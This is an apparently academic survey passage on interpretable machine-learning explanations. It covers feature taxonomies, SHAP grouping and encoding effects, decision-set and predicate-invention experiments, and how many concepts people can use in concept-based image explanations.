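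Their taxonomy has ten properties. Several of the examples below come from an imagined model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | Meaning | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Horsepower | Colour |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept its format | "Colour is blue", as yes or no | Colour, as a word |
| Model-ready | Has the final format used in training | Normalised horsepower | Horsepower in ordinary units |
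| Readable | Uses words and codes the reader knows | Age | x12 |
| Human-worded | Has the wording most natural to the reader | "The child has no siblings" | "The child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | Age | Logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Parents' missing birth dates |
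| Abstract concept | Combines measurements into an idea from the reader's field | "Participation" in an online course | Hours of video watched |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the recording | An estimated value that looks like a measured one |
| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it | "Total miles travelled per year" | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be a total, an average or a trend |

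The first three properties mostly matter to people who build models, the next three to people who make decisions with them, and the last four to both. "Simulatable" here refers to the feature itself, not to the model's output.

A feature can do well on one side of this list and badly on the other. The engineered feature x12 might predict speed very well but mean nothing to a driver. An overall "quality" rating for the car suits both the model and the reader, but the reader cannot trace it back to any measurement. "Failing kidneys" had the same drawback when it hid a patient's creatinine value.

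More abstract features are not always better for experts. Teachers of online courses found concepts like participation useful, but clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals. Security analysts found raw network logs more useful than the features computed from them.

The need for meaningful features also depends on the reader's purpose. Screeners trusted their own way of making decisions and mainly wanted the model to point out things they had missed. Zytek and colleagues suggest that people who want to learn about a domain may be content with understandable features, even if those are less meaningful. If developers allowed only features that already seem plausible, the model could not discover unexpected patterns.

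### From the model's columns to the screener's list

The taxonomy distinguishes two *feature spaces*, or formats for the same data. The model calculates in the model-ready feature space, while the interpretable feature space is the one most useful to the reader. To make data model-ready, developers often rescale numbers to a common range and use *one-hot encoding*, which replaces each categorical feature with yes-or-no columns. Most explanation software returns its attributions in the model-ready format.

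*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts explanations to the reader's format. The invented example below shows the main steps for one child, with contributions given relative to the average case.

| Column in the model | Value | Contribution | What the screener reads | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| referrals_scaled | 1.5 | +0.36 | Five past referrals | +0.36 |
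| age_under_1 | 0 | −0.05 | Child is between 1 and 3 years old | +0.20 |
| age_1_to_3 | 1 | +0.20 | | |
| age_4_plus | 0 | +0.05 | | |
| court_07 | 1 | +0.30 | Family has been involved with the courts | +0.10 |
| court_12 | 1 | −0.25 | | |
| court_19 | 1 | +0.05 | | |
| **Total** | | **+0.66** | | **+0.66** |

1. **Undo the scaling.** The developer had subtracted the average number of referrals, 2, and divided by the standard deviation, also 2. The original value is therefore 1.5 × 2 + 2 = 5. The contribution stays the same because only the label on the value has changed.
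2. **Merge the one-hot columns.** The three age columns answer a single question, so the software shows the one true answer and adds up the contributions: −0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = +0.20.
3. **Group the codes.** The court codes mean nothing to a screener, so the developer puts them under a named category and adds up their contributions too.

The screener gets three statements instead of seven columns. Some conversions are impossible. For example, if the model received only the total number of referrals, nobody can divide that total's contribution between referrals for physical abuse and referrals for emotional abuse. Pyreal stops at such a conversion or skips it.

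Zytek and colleagues tested whether readers prefer the converted form by showing 94 people explanations of predictions about house prices and students' grades. The attributions came from SHAP, as in Sibyl. Among people without experience in real estate, those with little data expertise rated the converted explanations 3.06 out of 5 for usefulness on average and the model's format 2.40. Those with more data expertise preferred the model's format, 3.01 to 2.73. People who had worked in real estate rated the converted version only slightly higher, 2.88 to 2.72, and one of them asked whether "−0.62" bedrooms meant that the home had less than one room.

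In a second study, 20 new participants saw the two versions side by side. The 12 with little data expertise chose the converted version in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the other eight chose it in 61 of 80. Perhaps people used to normalised values only notice how awkward those values are when they see a plainer version alongside.

The conversion also merged columns, so these preferences may partly reflect a shorter list. Usefulness ratings don't measure understanding, though the comments suggest it may have improved. Seven comments on the converted explanations questioned the model's reasoning, such as the large effect of median income, while only one comment on the unconverted explanations did.

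### What a merged total hides

Suppose court_07 means a parent is on probation, court_12 means the mother has obtained a protective order against a violent former partner, and court_19 means someone missed a hearing. Their contributions of +0.30, −0.25 and +0.05 add up to +0.10 when merged into one category. The screener sees a minor risk factor but not the strong protective one. The table could avoid this by keeping the category but showing risk (+0.35) and protection (−0.25) separately, which adds one more number.

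A developer could also hide an effect on purpose. *The Need for Interpretable Features* gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending and raises the predicted risk for Black people. Its developer could include race in a broad category called "socioeconomic factors", and the explanation would no longer show what race contributed.

### The Shapley value depends on the units

In the court example, the software calculated a contribution for each column and then added the contributions together. It could also treat the group as one unit from the start, which can give a different answer.

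SHAP estimates *Shapley values*, which come from a method for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game. Let N be the set of n features and v(S) the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. In other words, the features become known one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in output when its turn comes. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders.

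If a model outputs 1 only for an infant with a past referral and no trusted adult nearby, and v is 0 until all three facts are known, the last fact to become known gets all the credit. Each fact comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives 1/3. The referral and the lack of a trusted adult together receive 2/3.

If a developer combines those two features into one unit called "family situation", only two units remain. Each comes last in one of the two orders, so each receives 1/2. The share for family situation falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and the share for the child's age rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither the model nor the child has changed.

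Researchers disagree about which answer to use. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) argue that summing the Shapley values of one-hot columns is wrong, because the sum differs from the Shapley value of the original category. In their artificial example, encoding could even reverse the value's sign. In a model of census data with four categorical features, switching between the two methods changed the ranking of features for 10% of 5,000 people. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) takes the other side, appealing to the intuition that merging some variables should not change the scores of the rest, because their influence stays the same. In the example above, however, merging does change the score for the child's age.

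Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the two methods agree if the model adds up a separate contribution from each group and the groups are statistically independent. A linear model like the county's meets the first condition. Its groups are probably correlated, but summing still gives the same result with versions of SHAP that ignore correlations. The three-fact example does not meet the first condition because the facts matter only in combination.

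Jullum and colleagues prefer to calculate values for whole groups, partly because it is much faster. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion. In a car insurance example, they grouped 23 features into personal information, track record and car information. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three past claims, personal information lowered the predicted risk of a claim and track record raised it. They acknowledge that grouping can hide the contributions of individual features, as it did with the protective order.

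### Recoding a feature before the calculation

Developers can also change the explanation by recoding a feature before they calculate attributions. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this on US census data with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. They then sorted ages into 12 equal bands and replaced each age with the median of its band. With the same model, the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

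Across the data set, grouping ages into bands moved age by up to 20 places in the ranking. Hwang and colleagues retrained the model for each comparison, so some of the movement may reflect real differences between the models. They kept the model fixed in a second set of experiments, which imitated a company trying to hide its use of age or race from an auditor. In data on public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. The contributions still added up to the model's original yes-or-no answer in 98% of cases, so an auditor who checked only that would have missed the manipulation.

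This complicates the advice from child welfare, because screeners liked age bands such as infant, toddler and teenager, and often relied on them. Bands based on child development are easier to understand than bands of equal width, but both discard differences within a band. A developer who merges contributions after calculating them can keep the original numbers for anyone who asks, but one who recodes the features beforehand never calculates those numbers.

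Feature rankings can change even when the encoding stays the same. Many versions of SHAP fill in unknown features from a random sample of other people's data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran such versions on the same model and person with new samples of 100 people. For one rejected loan applicant, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. To measure the effect of regrouping with these versions, a researcher first has to measure how much the ranking changes without it.

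## Rules that define new terms

The child-welfare screeners received explanations in words they already used. An explanation can also define new terms, which Doshi-Velez and Kim thought might reduce how much a person has to process at once. Researchers at Harvard University and Google tested this idea in 2018 and 2019, and both times people were slower with the defined terms than without them.

### Decision sets

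The experiments used *decision sets*, which are collections of independent if-then rules. A reader looks for a rule whose conditions the case meets and takes its output. In a rule list, by contrast, a rule applies only if no rule above it did, so the reader has to start at the top. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, chose decision sets partly because people in an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a rule list.

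The example below, about recommending food to an alien, is simplified from one in the earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018).

| Version | Rules |
|---|---|
| Condition written out | If it is the weekend and the alien is checking the news or coughing, recommend fruit and grains |
| Defined term | If the alien is checking the news or coughing, it is "windy" |
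| | If it is the weekend and "windy", recommend fruit and grains |

Both versions give the same output for every alien. The second is one line longer, but any further rule that uses the same two conditions can replace them with one word.

Developers who learn decision sets from data can penalise the number of rules, the number of terms in a rule or the overlap between rules, just as SLIM penalises each additional feature. Each penalty may make the model less accurate, so developers benefit from knowing which ones help readers most.

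### Meals and medicines for aliens

Lage and colleagues made up aliens to keep people's own ideas about food and medicine from influencing their answers. In the recipe domain, participants read that a machine-learning system had worked out which foods each alien liked in which circumstances, such as at the weekend or when laughing. In the clinical domain, they read that it had worked out which drugs suited which symptoms. The researchers actually wrote all the rules by hand, with the same logical structure in both domains. Each question was about a different alien, so what participants learned about one didn't help them with the next.

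A dictionary on the screen listed the items in each category, such as bagels, rice and pasta under grains. Each invented drug's name started with the same letter as its class, so Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were antibiotics.

Participants did three tasks with the rules. For simulation, they read three facts about an alien and chose a meal or treatment that the rules would recommend. For verification, they also saw a recommendation and judged whether it agreed with the rules. For the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one of the facts, for example from "hoarse" to "anxious", would change the answer to the verification question.

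Three experiments each varied one kind of complexity. One varied the size of the decision set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each output. Another used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions, such as "checking the news or coughing", and the rules either contained each combination in full wherever it occurred or defined a name for it. A third varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5 times.

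With two domains, this made six experiments. The researchers recruited 150 people for each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 900 in total, and paid them $3 for about 19 minutes. They told participants to put accuracy before speed. The analysis included the 367 people (41%) who answered all three practice questions correctly in one of two rounds and passed a check for very long pauses.

Some of the excluded participants were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the logic too hard. The results therefore describe people who could already handle rules with "and" and "or". Lage and colleagues defend the exclusions by arguing that real users of such models would have training. For explanations aimed at the general public, the high failure rate may matter more than any difference between the versions.

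### What slowed people down

Both studies used regressions to estimate how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer. The 2018 study recruited 600 people, included 452 of them in its analysis, and used only the verification task. In the table, bold figures are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The 2019 paper ran 66 tests, so a result needs a p-value below about 0.0008.

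| Change to the rules | 2018, clinical | 2018, recipe | 2019, clinical | 2019, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | **+3.3 s** | **+3.8 s** | **+1.2 s** | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +1.7 s | +1.3 s | **+2.4 s** | +1.6 s |
| One more combination of conditions | **+4.6 s** | **+8.4 s** | **+6.0 s** | **+5.9 s** |
| Combinations written out instead of named | **−11.8 s** | **−15.3 s** | **−13.0 s** | **−7.9 s** |
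| Facts repeated one more time | +2.1 s | **+2.4 s** | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

Lage and colleagues conclude that new terms matter most, size matters less, and repetition has little effect. They suggest that developers worry less about overlap between rules and more about length and new terms.

The ranking of size and repetition depends partly on the ranges tested. Going from 2 to 10 lines added eight or nine seconds, while going from 2 to 5 repetitions added three to six. But each extra repetition added about as much time as each extra line. The estimates for repetition were less certain, but the effect was significant in the recipe domain of the 2018 study, so these data are a weak basis for ignoring repetition.

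None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. In the apartment experiments, a larger model had led to larger errors, but those participants had to do arithmetic. Participants in the 2019 study could take as long as they needed to get the answer right. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that time pressure lowered accuracy considerably, so they expect people with a deadline to make more mistakes with complex rules instead of taking longer.

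The 2018 results are less uniform. In the clinical domain, people were less accurate with longer explanations but more accurate when there were more combinations. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some difficult tasks make people think more slowly and carefully. If so, a slower answer does not always mean the explanation is worse.

Participants mostly rated questions as harder when they took longer to answer. But workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which gave them another reason to dislike slow questions. The ratings may therefore not show that designers can simply ask people which rules are easier.

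The labels of the two domains may be swapped in some of these results. According to the 2019 paper's text, the number of lines and output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe domain, but according to its results table, they did so only in the clinical domain. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, contains the same contradiction. The text and table also have the domains swapped in three other places, so a single labelling mistake could explain all four discrepancies. The 13 seconds might then belong to the recipe domain and the 8 seconds to the clinical one. The main finding would still hold, because defined terms significantly slowed people down in both.

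### What the extra seconds paid for

The six seconds for each additional combination is an average across named and written-out combinations, which the regression pooled. It therefore doesn't isolate the time added by a new name.

Total content also grew with the number of combinations. In the longer report, Lage and colleagues explain that every decision set had four lines plus one for each defined term, so a version with one term had five lines and a version with five terms had nine. Participants also needed every combination to reach the answer. The six seconds therefore include time for more text and more reasoning, and in half of the conditions for a new name as well.

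Comparing the named and written-out versions tests naming better, because both versions have the same logic. The difference of 13 or 8 seconds is for a whole question, and questions had three combinations on average. If each defined term contributed equally, it added about four seconds in one domain and three in the other. The regression fitted the same difference regardless of the number of terms, so it cannot show whether the added time per term rises or falls with more terms.

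Some of this extra time may come from the three added lines. At the 2019 rate of about one second per line, they would account for only three or four of the 8 to 13 seconds. At the 2018 rates, they would account for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 seconds. Narayanan and colleagues thought that naming had a larger effect than the added lines, but by this rough calculation the lines could account for most of the extra time in their own study. Neither rate fits definitions very well, because people had to use every definition but could skip ordinary rules that did not apply.

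The rest may come from how people search. Suppose an alien is coughing and it is the weekend. With the written-out rule, a reader can find both "weekend" and "coughing" in the same line. With the defined term, "coughing" leads to "windy", which is not among the facts about the alien, so the reader has to remember it and look for it in the other rules.

Lage and colleagues offer two explanations. Definitions may make a decision set harder to scan, or people may prefer to work through one long line rather than two short ones. If scanning is the problem, highlighting the relevant lines might help. They also recommend testing terms that are more familiar or that appear more often in the rules.

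### When a definition pays for itself

Suppose five rules in a decision set all depend on the same four conditions. Writing out the conditions in every rule takes 20 entries. Defining a term for them takes nine, four in the definition and one in each rule. This saves 11 entries across the decision set, but someone who checks a single rule must read five entries instead of four, the term and its four conditions.

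| Entries to read | Written out | New defined term | Term the reader already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Two rules | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| All five rules | 20 | 9 | 5 |

If the same k conditions appear in r rules, writing them out each time takes kr entries. Defining a term for them takes k + r entries, with k in the definition and one in each rule. The term saves space only if (k − 1)(r − 1) is greater than 1. With two conditions and two rules, both versions take four entries.

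The alien experiments were close to that break-even point. Each defined term appeared only twice in the rules, so a term for two conditions, like "windy", would have saved nothing. Participants also had to learn new definitions for every alien and could forget them after one question. A clinician who uses the same model every day would eventually be in the last column of the table, if the definitions stay the same.

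The number of entries doesn't fully explain the results. If a two-condition term appears twice and a participant reads everything, the versions with and without the definition contain the same number of entries, yet people were clearly slower with the defined terms. Moving between lines and remembering intermediate results probably also takes time, so a definition may need to be reused more often than this calculation suggests before it saves a reader any time.

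### An invented term for "parent"

Inductive logic programming systems learn logical rules from examples. Some also add new terms to their original vocabulary, which is called *predicate invention*. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested whether these terms help people understand the rules.

They used family relations written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Without an invented term, defining a great-grandparent takes eight rules, one for each possible sequence of three fathers or mothers. With a term for "father or mother", it takes one rule plus a two-line definition of the term. The programs called this term "p1", so readers had to work out that it meant "parent".

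The savings varied widely among the four relations in the experiment. The table shows the number of rules and conditions in each program.

| Relation | Without the invented term | With the invented term |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 rules, 4 conditions | 3 rules, 4 conditions |
| Grandparent | 4 rules, 8 conditions | 3 rules, 4 conditions |
| Great-grandparent | 8 rules, 24 conditions | 3 rules, 5 conditions |
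| Ancestor | 4 rules, 6 conditions | 4 rules, 5 conditions |

The 78 participants were cognitive science students who had taken at least one Prolog course. They saw two of the relations with the invented term and two without, and answered seven questions about each. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw only the labels "q1" and "q2".

The invented term did not help in general. It may have helped with the great-grandparent relation, where it saved the most, but only for students who saw the meaningless labels and did not have to name the relation before answering. With the term, these students scored about 1.6 points higher out of seven. This is weak evidence (p = 0.09), though it fits the arithmetic. They could also use what they had learned about p1 for all seven questions, whereas each definition in the alien experiments applied to only one question.

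Familiar words had a somewhat clearer effect. Scores for the grandfather relation were about 1.6 points higher with "father" and "mother" than with q1 and q2 (p = 0.03). Scores for great-grandparent were also higher, but not significantly (p = 0.07).

Students who correctly named a relation also scored higher on questions about it. For ancestor, they averaged 5.8 points, compared with 3.1 for students who gave a wrong name. The correct names were probably more a sign of understanding than its cause. Connecting a new definition to a familiar word might help people understand it, but students who have understood the rules for any other reason will also find them easier to name. When Schmid and colleagues asked some students to name each relation before answering the questions, scores did not generally improve.

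Expertise also made a difference. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic, 13 answered everything correctly, and neither familiar words nor invented terms helped. About a third of the group made notes on their question sheets, and some of these notes showed that the students who wrote them had named the relations before answering, without being told to.

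### A term that replaces a search

A defined term can also save people work that has little to do with reading. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns occupying cells on a map of islands, and won by holding three cells on the same island or three with the same resource.

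An earlier system, MIGO, learned to play noughts and crosses from little more than the rules. Its strategy for winning in two moves was to choose a move that left the opponent no immediate win and guaranteed MIGO a winning move after any reply. To follow this strategy, a person has to imagine each reply and look for a winning answer.

Ai and colleagues gave their system, MIPlain, an additional term for the number of pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain's strategy was to choose a move that leaves the player with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins on the next turn. A person can apply this rule by counting the pairs in one position.

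"Windy" had no comparable advantage, because people had to check the same conditions with or without it. With the number of pairs, people can skip most of the looking ahead, and they use the term again in the strategy for winning in three moves.

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the rules can be and how much a person has to keep track of while applying them. Compared with people who had learned without help, those who received explanations within the window later played significantly better, and those who received explanations outside it played significantly worse. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to rules that required too much searching and provided no shortcuts.

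This is a more serious problem than a delay of 13 seconds, since these people would have been better off with no explanation. Showing the coefficients of the eight-feature apartment model seems to have had a similar but smaller effect. However, Ai and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people classified new examples better after studying rules that a machine had learned from the training examples, so these results don't mean that machine-learned rules are generally bad teaching material.

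### Boolean complexity

The number of lines or conditions in a set of rules depends on how someone writes them. *Boolean complexity* avoids this by counting the conditions in the shortest formula with the same meaning. For example, "coughing and weekend, or coughing and rainy" contains four conditions, but it can be shortened to "coughing, and either weekend or rainy", which contains three, so its Boolean complexity is three.

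Jacob Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning*, found that people have more trouble learning concepts with higher Boolean complexity. Lage and colleagues took this as a reason to expect people to need more time for decision sets with more complicated logic.

But Boolean complexity cannot explain why defined terms slowed people down, because the two versions of the "windy" rule are logically equivalent. They have the same shortest formula and therefore the same Boolean complexity. Feldman's result is also about learning a concept, whereas participants in the alien experiments had the rules in front of them. For them, the arrangement of the rules on the screen mattered as well as the logic.

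Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared several formats for presenting credit-scoring models and found that people were most accurate with decision tables, which they also preferred.

### When people prefer longer rules

Developers have long assumed that people understand smaller models better. Ai and colleagues describe an early system for chess endgames that limited each definition to about seven rules, based on Miller's estimate of short-term memory capacity. Chess experts had already struggled to understand the large decision trees that computers had learned.

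Some studies nevertheless found that people sometimes favour larger models. Narayanan and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), who asked people to rank models by how understandable they were. Larger models sometimes ranked higher. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgements of how plausible rules were and found no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones.

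These studies measured opinions about rules, while the alien experiments measured how quickly people could use them. Adding conditions to a rule could make it more convincing, since people may see each one as another reason to believe it, but also slower to use, since they have to check them all.

Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) on systems that support clinical decisions. In that study, overly detailed explanations made people trust the system more but also rely on it too much, while short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust.

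## Named visual concepts in sets of 8, 16 and 32

A model that uses visual concepts in its explanations has to learn each one from examples, because nobody can define "red wing" in terms of pixels. The alien rules, by contrast, use terms such as "windy" whose definitions readers can look up. A concept is therefore a less certain unit than a rule or a floor area, since both the model and the person reading the explanation can misjudge whether a wing is red.

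### From photograph to concepts to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built image classifiers that use concepts to predict labels. One part of the model, g, takes a photograph and outputs a score for each concept. A second part, f, predicts the label from these scores alone, so the concepts are a bottleneck between the image and the label.

One dataset that Koh and colleagues used has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with labels for 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. The labels contained many errors, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. As a result, the cleaned labels describe the species and may be wrong about the particular bird in a photograph.

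The invented example below has three concepts and two species. The photograph shows a red-winged blackbird whose red patch is in shadow. Each species' score is the sum of the concept scores, each multiplied by that species' weight for the concept.

| Concept | Score from g | Weight for blackbird | Weight for crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | +1 | +4 |
| Red shoulder patch | 0.2 | +4 | −2 |
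| Cone-shaped beak | 0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| **Species score** | | **2.3** | **2.6** |

The crow's score is 0.3 higher than the blackbird's, so the model gives the crow a probability of 57%. A birdwatcher who recognises the red patch, even without knowing the species, can change the patch's score from 0.2 to 1. This raises the blackbird's score to 0.9 + 4 + 0.6 = 5.5 and lowers the crow's to 3.6 − 2 − 0.6 = 1.0, so the model gives the blackbird a probability of 99%.

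Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. It also lets a user ask what the model would have predicted if it had not seen a certain concept, which the apartment model's black-box display did not allow. But for the real bird model, this table has 112 rows and 200 columns of weights. Unless most of the weights are zero, the model's vocabulary size and explanation size are both 112.

### Three ways to train the two parts

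Developers can train g and f separately or together. In *independent* training, f learns from the correct concept labels and g's mistakes play no part. In *sequential* training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In *joint* training, both parts learn at once by minimising

label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ near zero, the model is an ordinary network that ignores the concepts. With a very large λ, it behaves like a sequential one.

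| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, read out afterwards |

Using concepts reduced accuracy somewhat on birds, though joint training recovered most of the loss. It did not reduce accuracy in a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The bottleneck models were also more accurate than an ordinary network when Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species had one kind of background in training and another in the test, so a robin might appear against the sky in training and on grass in the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models.

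Corrections helped in both tasks. The X-ray grades ran from 0 to 3, and replacing two of the ten concept scores with the true values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With birds, a large improvement took several corrections, even though each one covered a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colours. Independent models gained the most from corrections because their f was trained on correct labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes the drawback of this training, which is that f then has to work with imperfect predictions that were not in its training data. One joint X-ray model with a small λ became slightly worse when it received the true concepts, evidently because f had been using the "bone spur" score as a measure of something other than bone spurs.

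Koh and colleagues took all of these corrections from the dataset's labels instead of having people make them. They acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic because they assumed experts who never misidentify a concept.

### Concepts added afterwards and concepts without names

Retraining an existing network around a bottleneck takes a lot of computation. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), published by Been Kim and colleagues in 2018, instead looks for concepts in a network that has already been trained. A user supplies images that show a concept, for example stripes, and others that don't. The method finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets. It then tests how sensitive an output such as "zebra" is to a small step in that direction.

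Such a direction exists for almost any set of images, whether or not the network relies on the concept. Koh and colleagues tried to read the bird concepts out of the ordinary network in a similar way and got 9.3% wrong, about three times as many as with a bottleneck. They also point out that it is unclear how to change one concept alone in such a network, so a user can't correct a mistaken concept.

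Both approaches need someone to choose and label the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let the network find its own. Their model computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present in the input x and θᵢ(x) is its weight. Unlike the apartment model's coefficients, the weights can differ from one input to the next, but a penalty in training keeps them nearly constant for similar inputs. Other penalties push the network to describe each input with few concepts and to keep enough information to reconstruct it.

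Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's definition of a self-explaining model includes the condition "k is small", where k is the number of concepts, but they leave the number to the application. The concepts have no names, so the explanation shows each one through the training examples that activate it most. In a model of handwritten digits, one concept's examples were mostly sevens with a diagonal stroke, and another's were stylised twos. The explanation for a digit has only a handful of units, but for each one the reader must look through a grid of images and guess what the images have in common.

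### 125 people, four scenes

By 2022, concept methods had large vocabularies, with one drawing on 1,197 labelled concepts and another on 660. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how many concepts people can use. It cites evidence that people prefer concepts to heat maps or example images, but that preference doesn't show how many concepts they can use.

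Their explanations imitate a network that sorts photographs into scenes. For each scene, they add up points for the objects in the picture. One explanation of "bedroom" uses 37 concepts. It adds 4.2 points for a bed and 1.3 for sky, subtracts 1.5 for a coffee table, and changes the score only slightly for objects such as a flower.

The researchers recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three groups saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent. Explanations for four possible scenes appeared beside the list, and the screen recalculated the scenes' scores as participants marked concepts. Participants then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. Instead of concepts, a fourth group saw ten example images that the network had assigned to a scene.

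| Explanation | People | Photographs each | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 10 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 10 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 5 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 10 | 11.6 s | | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is recall, the share of the concepts in a photograph that people marked as present. The 32-concept group saw half as many photographs because the full set of photographs made the study too long and overwhelming.

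Afterwards, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, using bar charts that showed how often each explanation matched the network's output. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. One participant thought 32 was "a lot" but 16 was enough to predict well, while others chose the explanation that matched the network most often among those they considered manageable.

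### How firm is the limit of 32?

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay under 32 concepts, which they call an upper bound in their abstract. This bound reflects what people said they preferred. Nobody in the study used more than 32 concepts, so the results can't show that performance gets worse beyond that point.

The results for 8 to 32 concepts don't suggest a threshold either. People recognised a smaller share of the concepts in longer lists, but their predictions stayed about 64% accurate. The weights may explain this, because someone who spots the bed but misses the flower will still predict "bedroom". The result favours 8 concepts over 32, since people reached about the same accuracy in just over a third of the time.

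Yet the experiment also removed the main advantage of longer lists, which is that an explanation with more concepts can match the network on more photographs, as the bar charts showed. The researchers used only photographs on which the explanation and the network agreed, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100% with any of the lists. In practice, a designer would have to weigh the extra 29 seconds against a more faithful explanation.

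Recall may have fallen because people hurried, spending about 2.2 seconds per concept with the short list and 1.4 with the long one. The additional concepts may also have been harder to spot. The method that produced the explanations favours the most useful concepts, and the 32nd most useful object in a room is probably less conspicuous than the bed. Either way, the task was harder than reading a normal explanation, because people had to check every item themselves instead of being told what the model had detected.

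Ramaswamy and colleagues also calculated accuracy for the concept groups in an unusual way, by taking the scene with the highest score based on the concepts each person marked. The resulting figures measure how often mistakes in recognising objects lead to the wrong scene, and are weak evidence of whether people understood the explanation. The example-image group did not have the benefit of this calculation, but its accuracy still came within five percentage points of the concept groups'. If the reported standard deviations describe differences between participants, that gap is smaller than its standard error of nearly eight points, so the study doesn't show that concepts were better than examples.

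These recognition rates also matter for concept bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues' simulated expert never made a mistake, but people checking for only eight everyday objects missed more than a quarter of those present. A birdwatcher would judge beaks more accurately than a layperson would, but how much more accurately is unknown.

An explanation can show only a few concepts and still draw on a large vocabulary. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts but search for two kinds of minimal set. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the model's output when the method erases all the others from the model's internal representation. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal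 set whose erasure changes the output. One of their search methods limits sets to two concepts, because short explanations tended to apply to the most images.

One image can have many minimal explanations. For correctly classified cars, one search found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each explanation recurs across images and report the most frequent. A reader shown the one-unit explanation "harbour" doesn't see the hundreds of equally valid alternatives for the same photograph.

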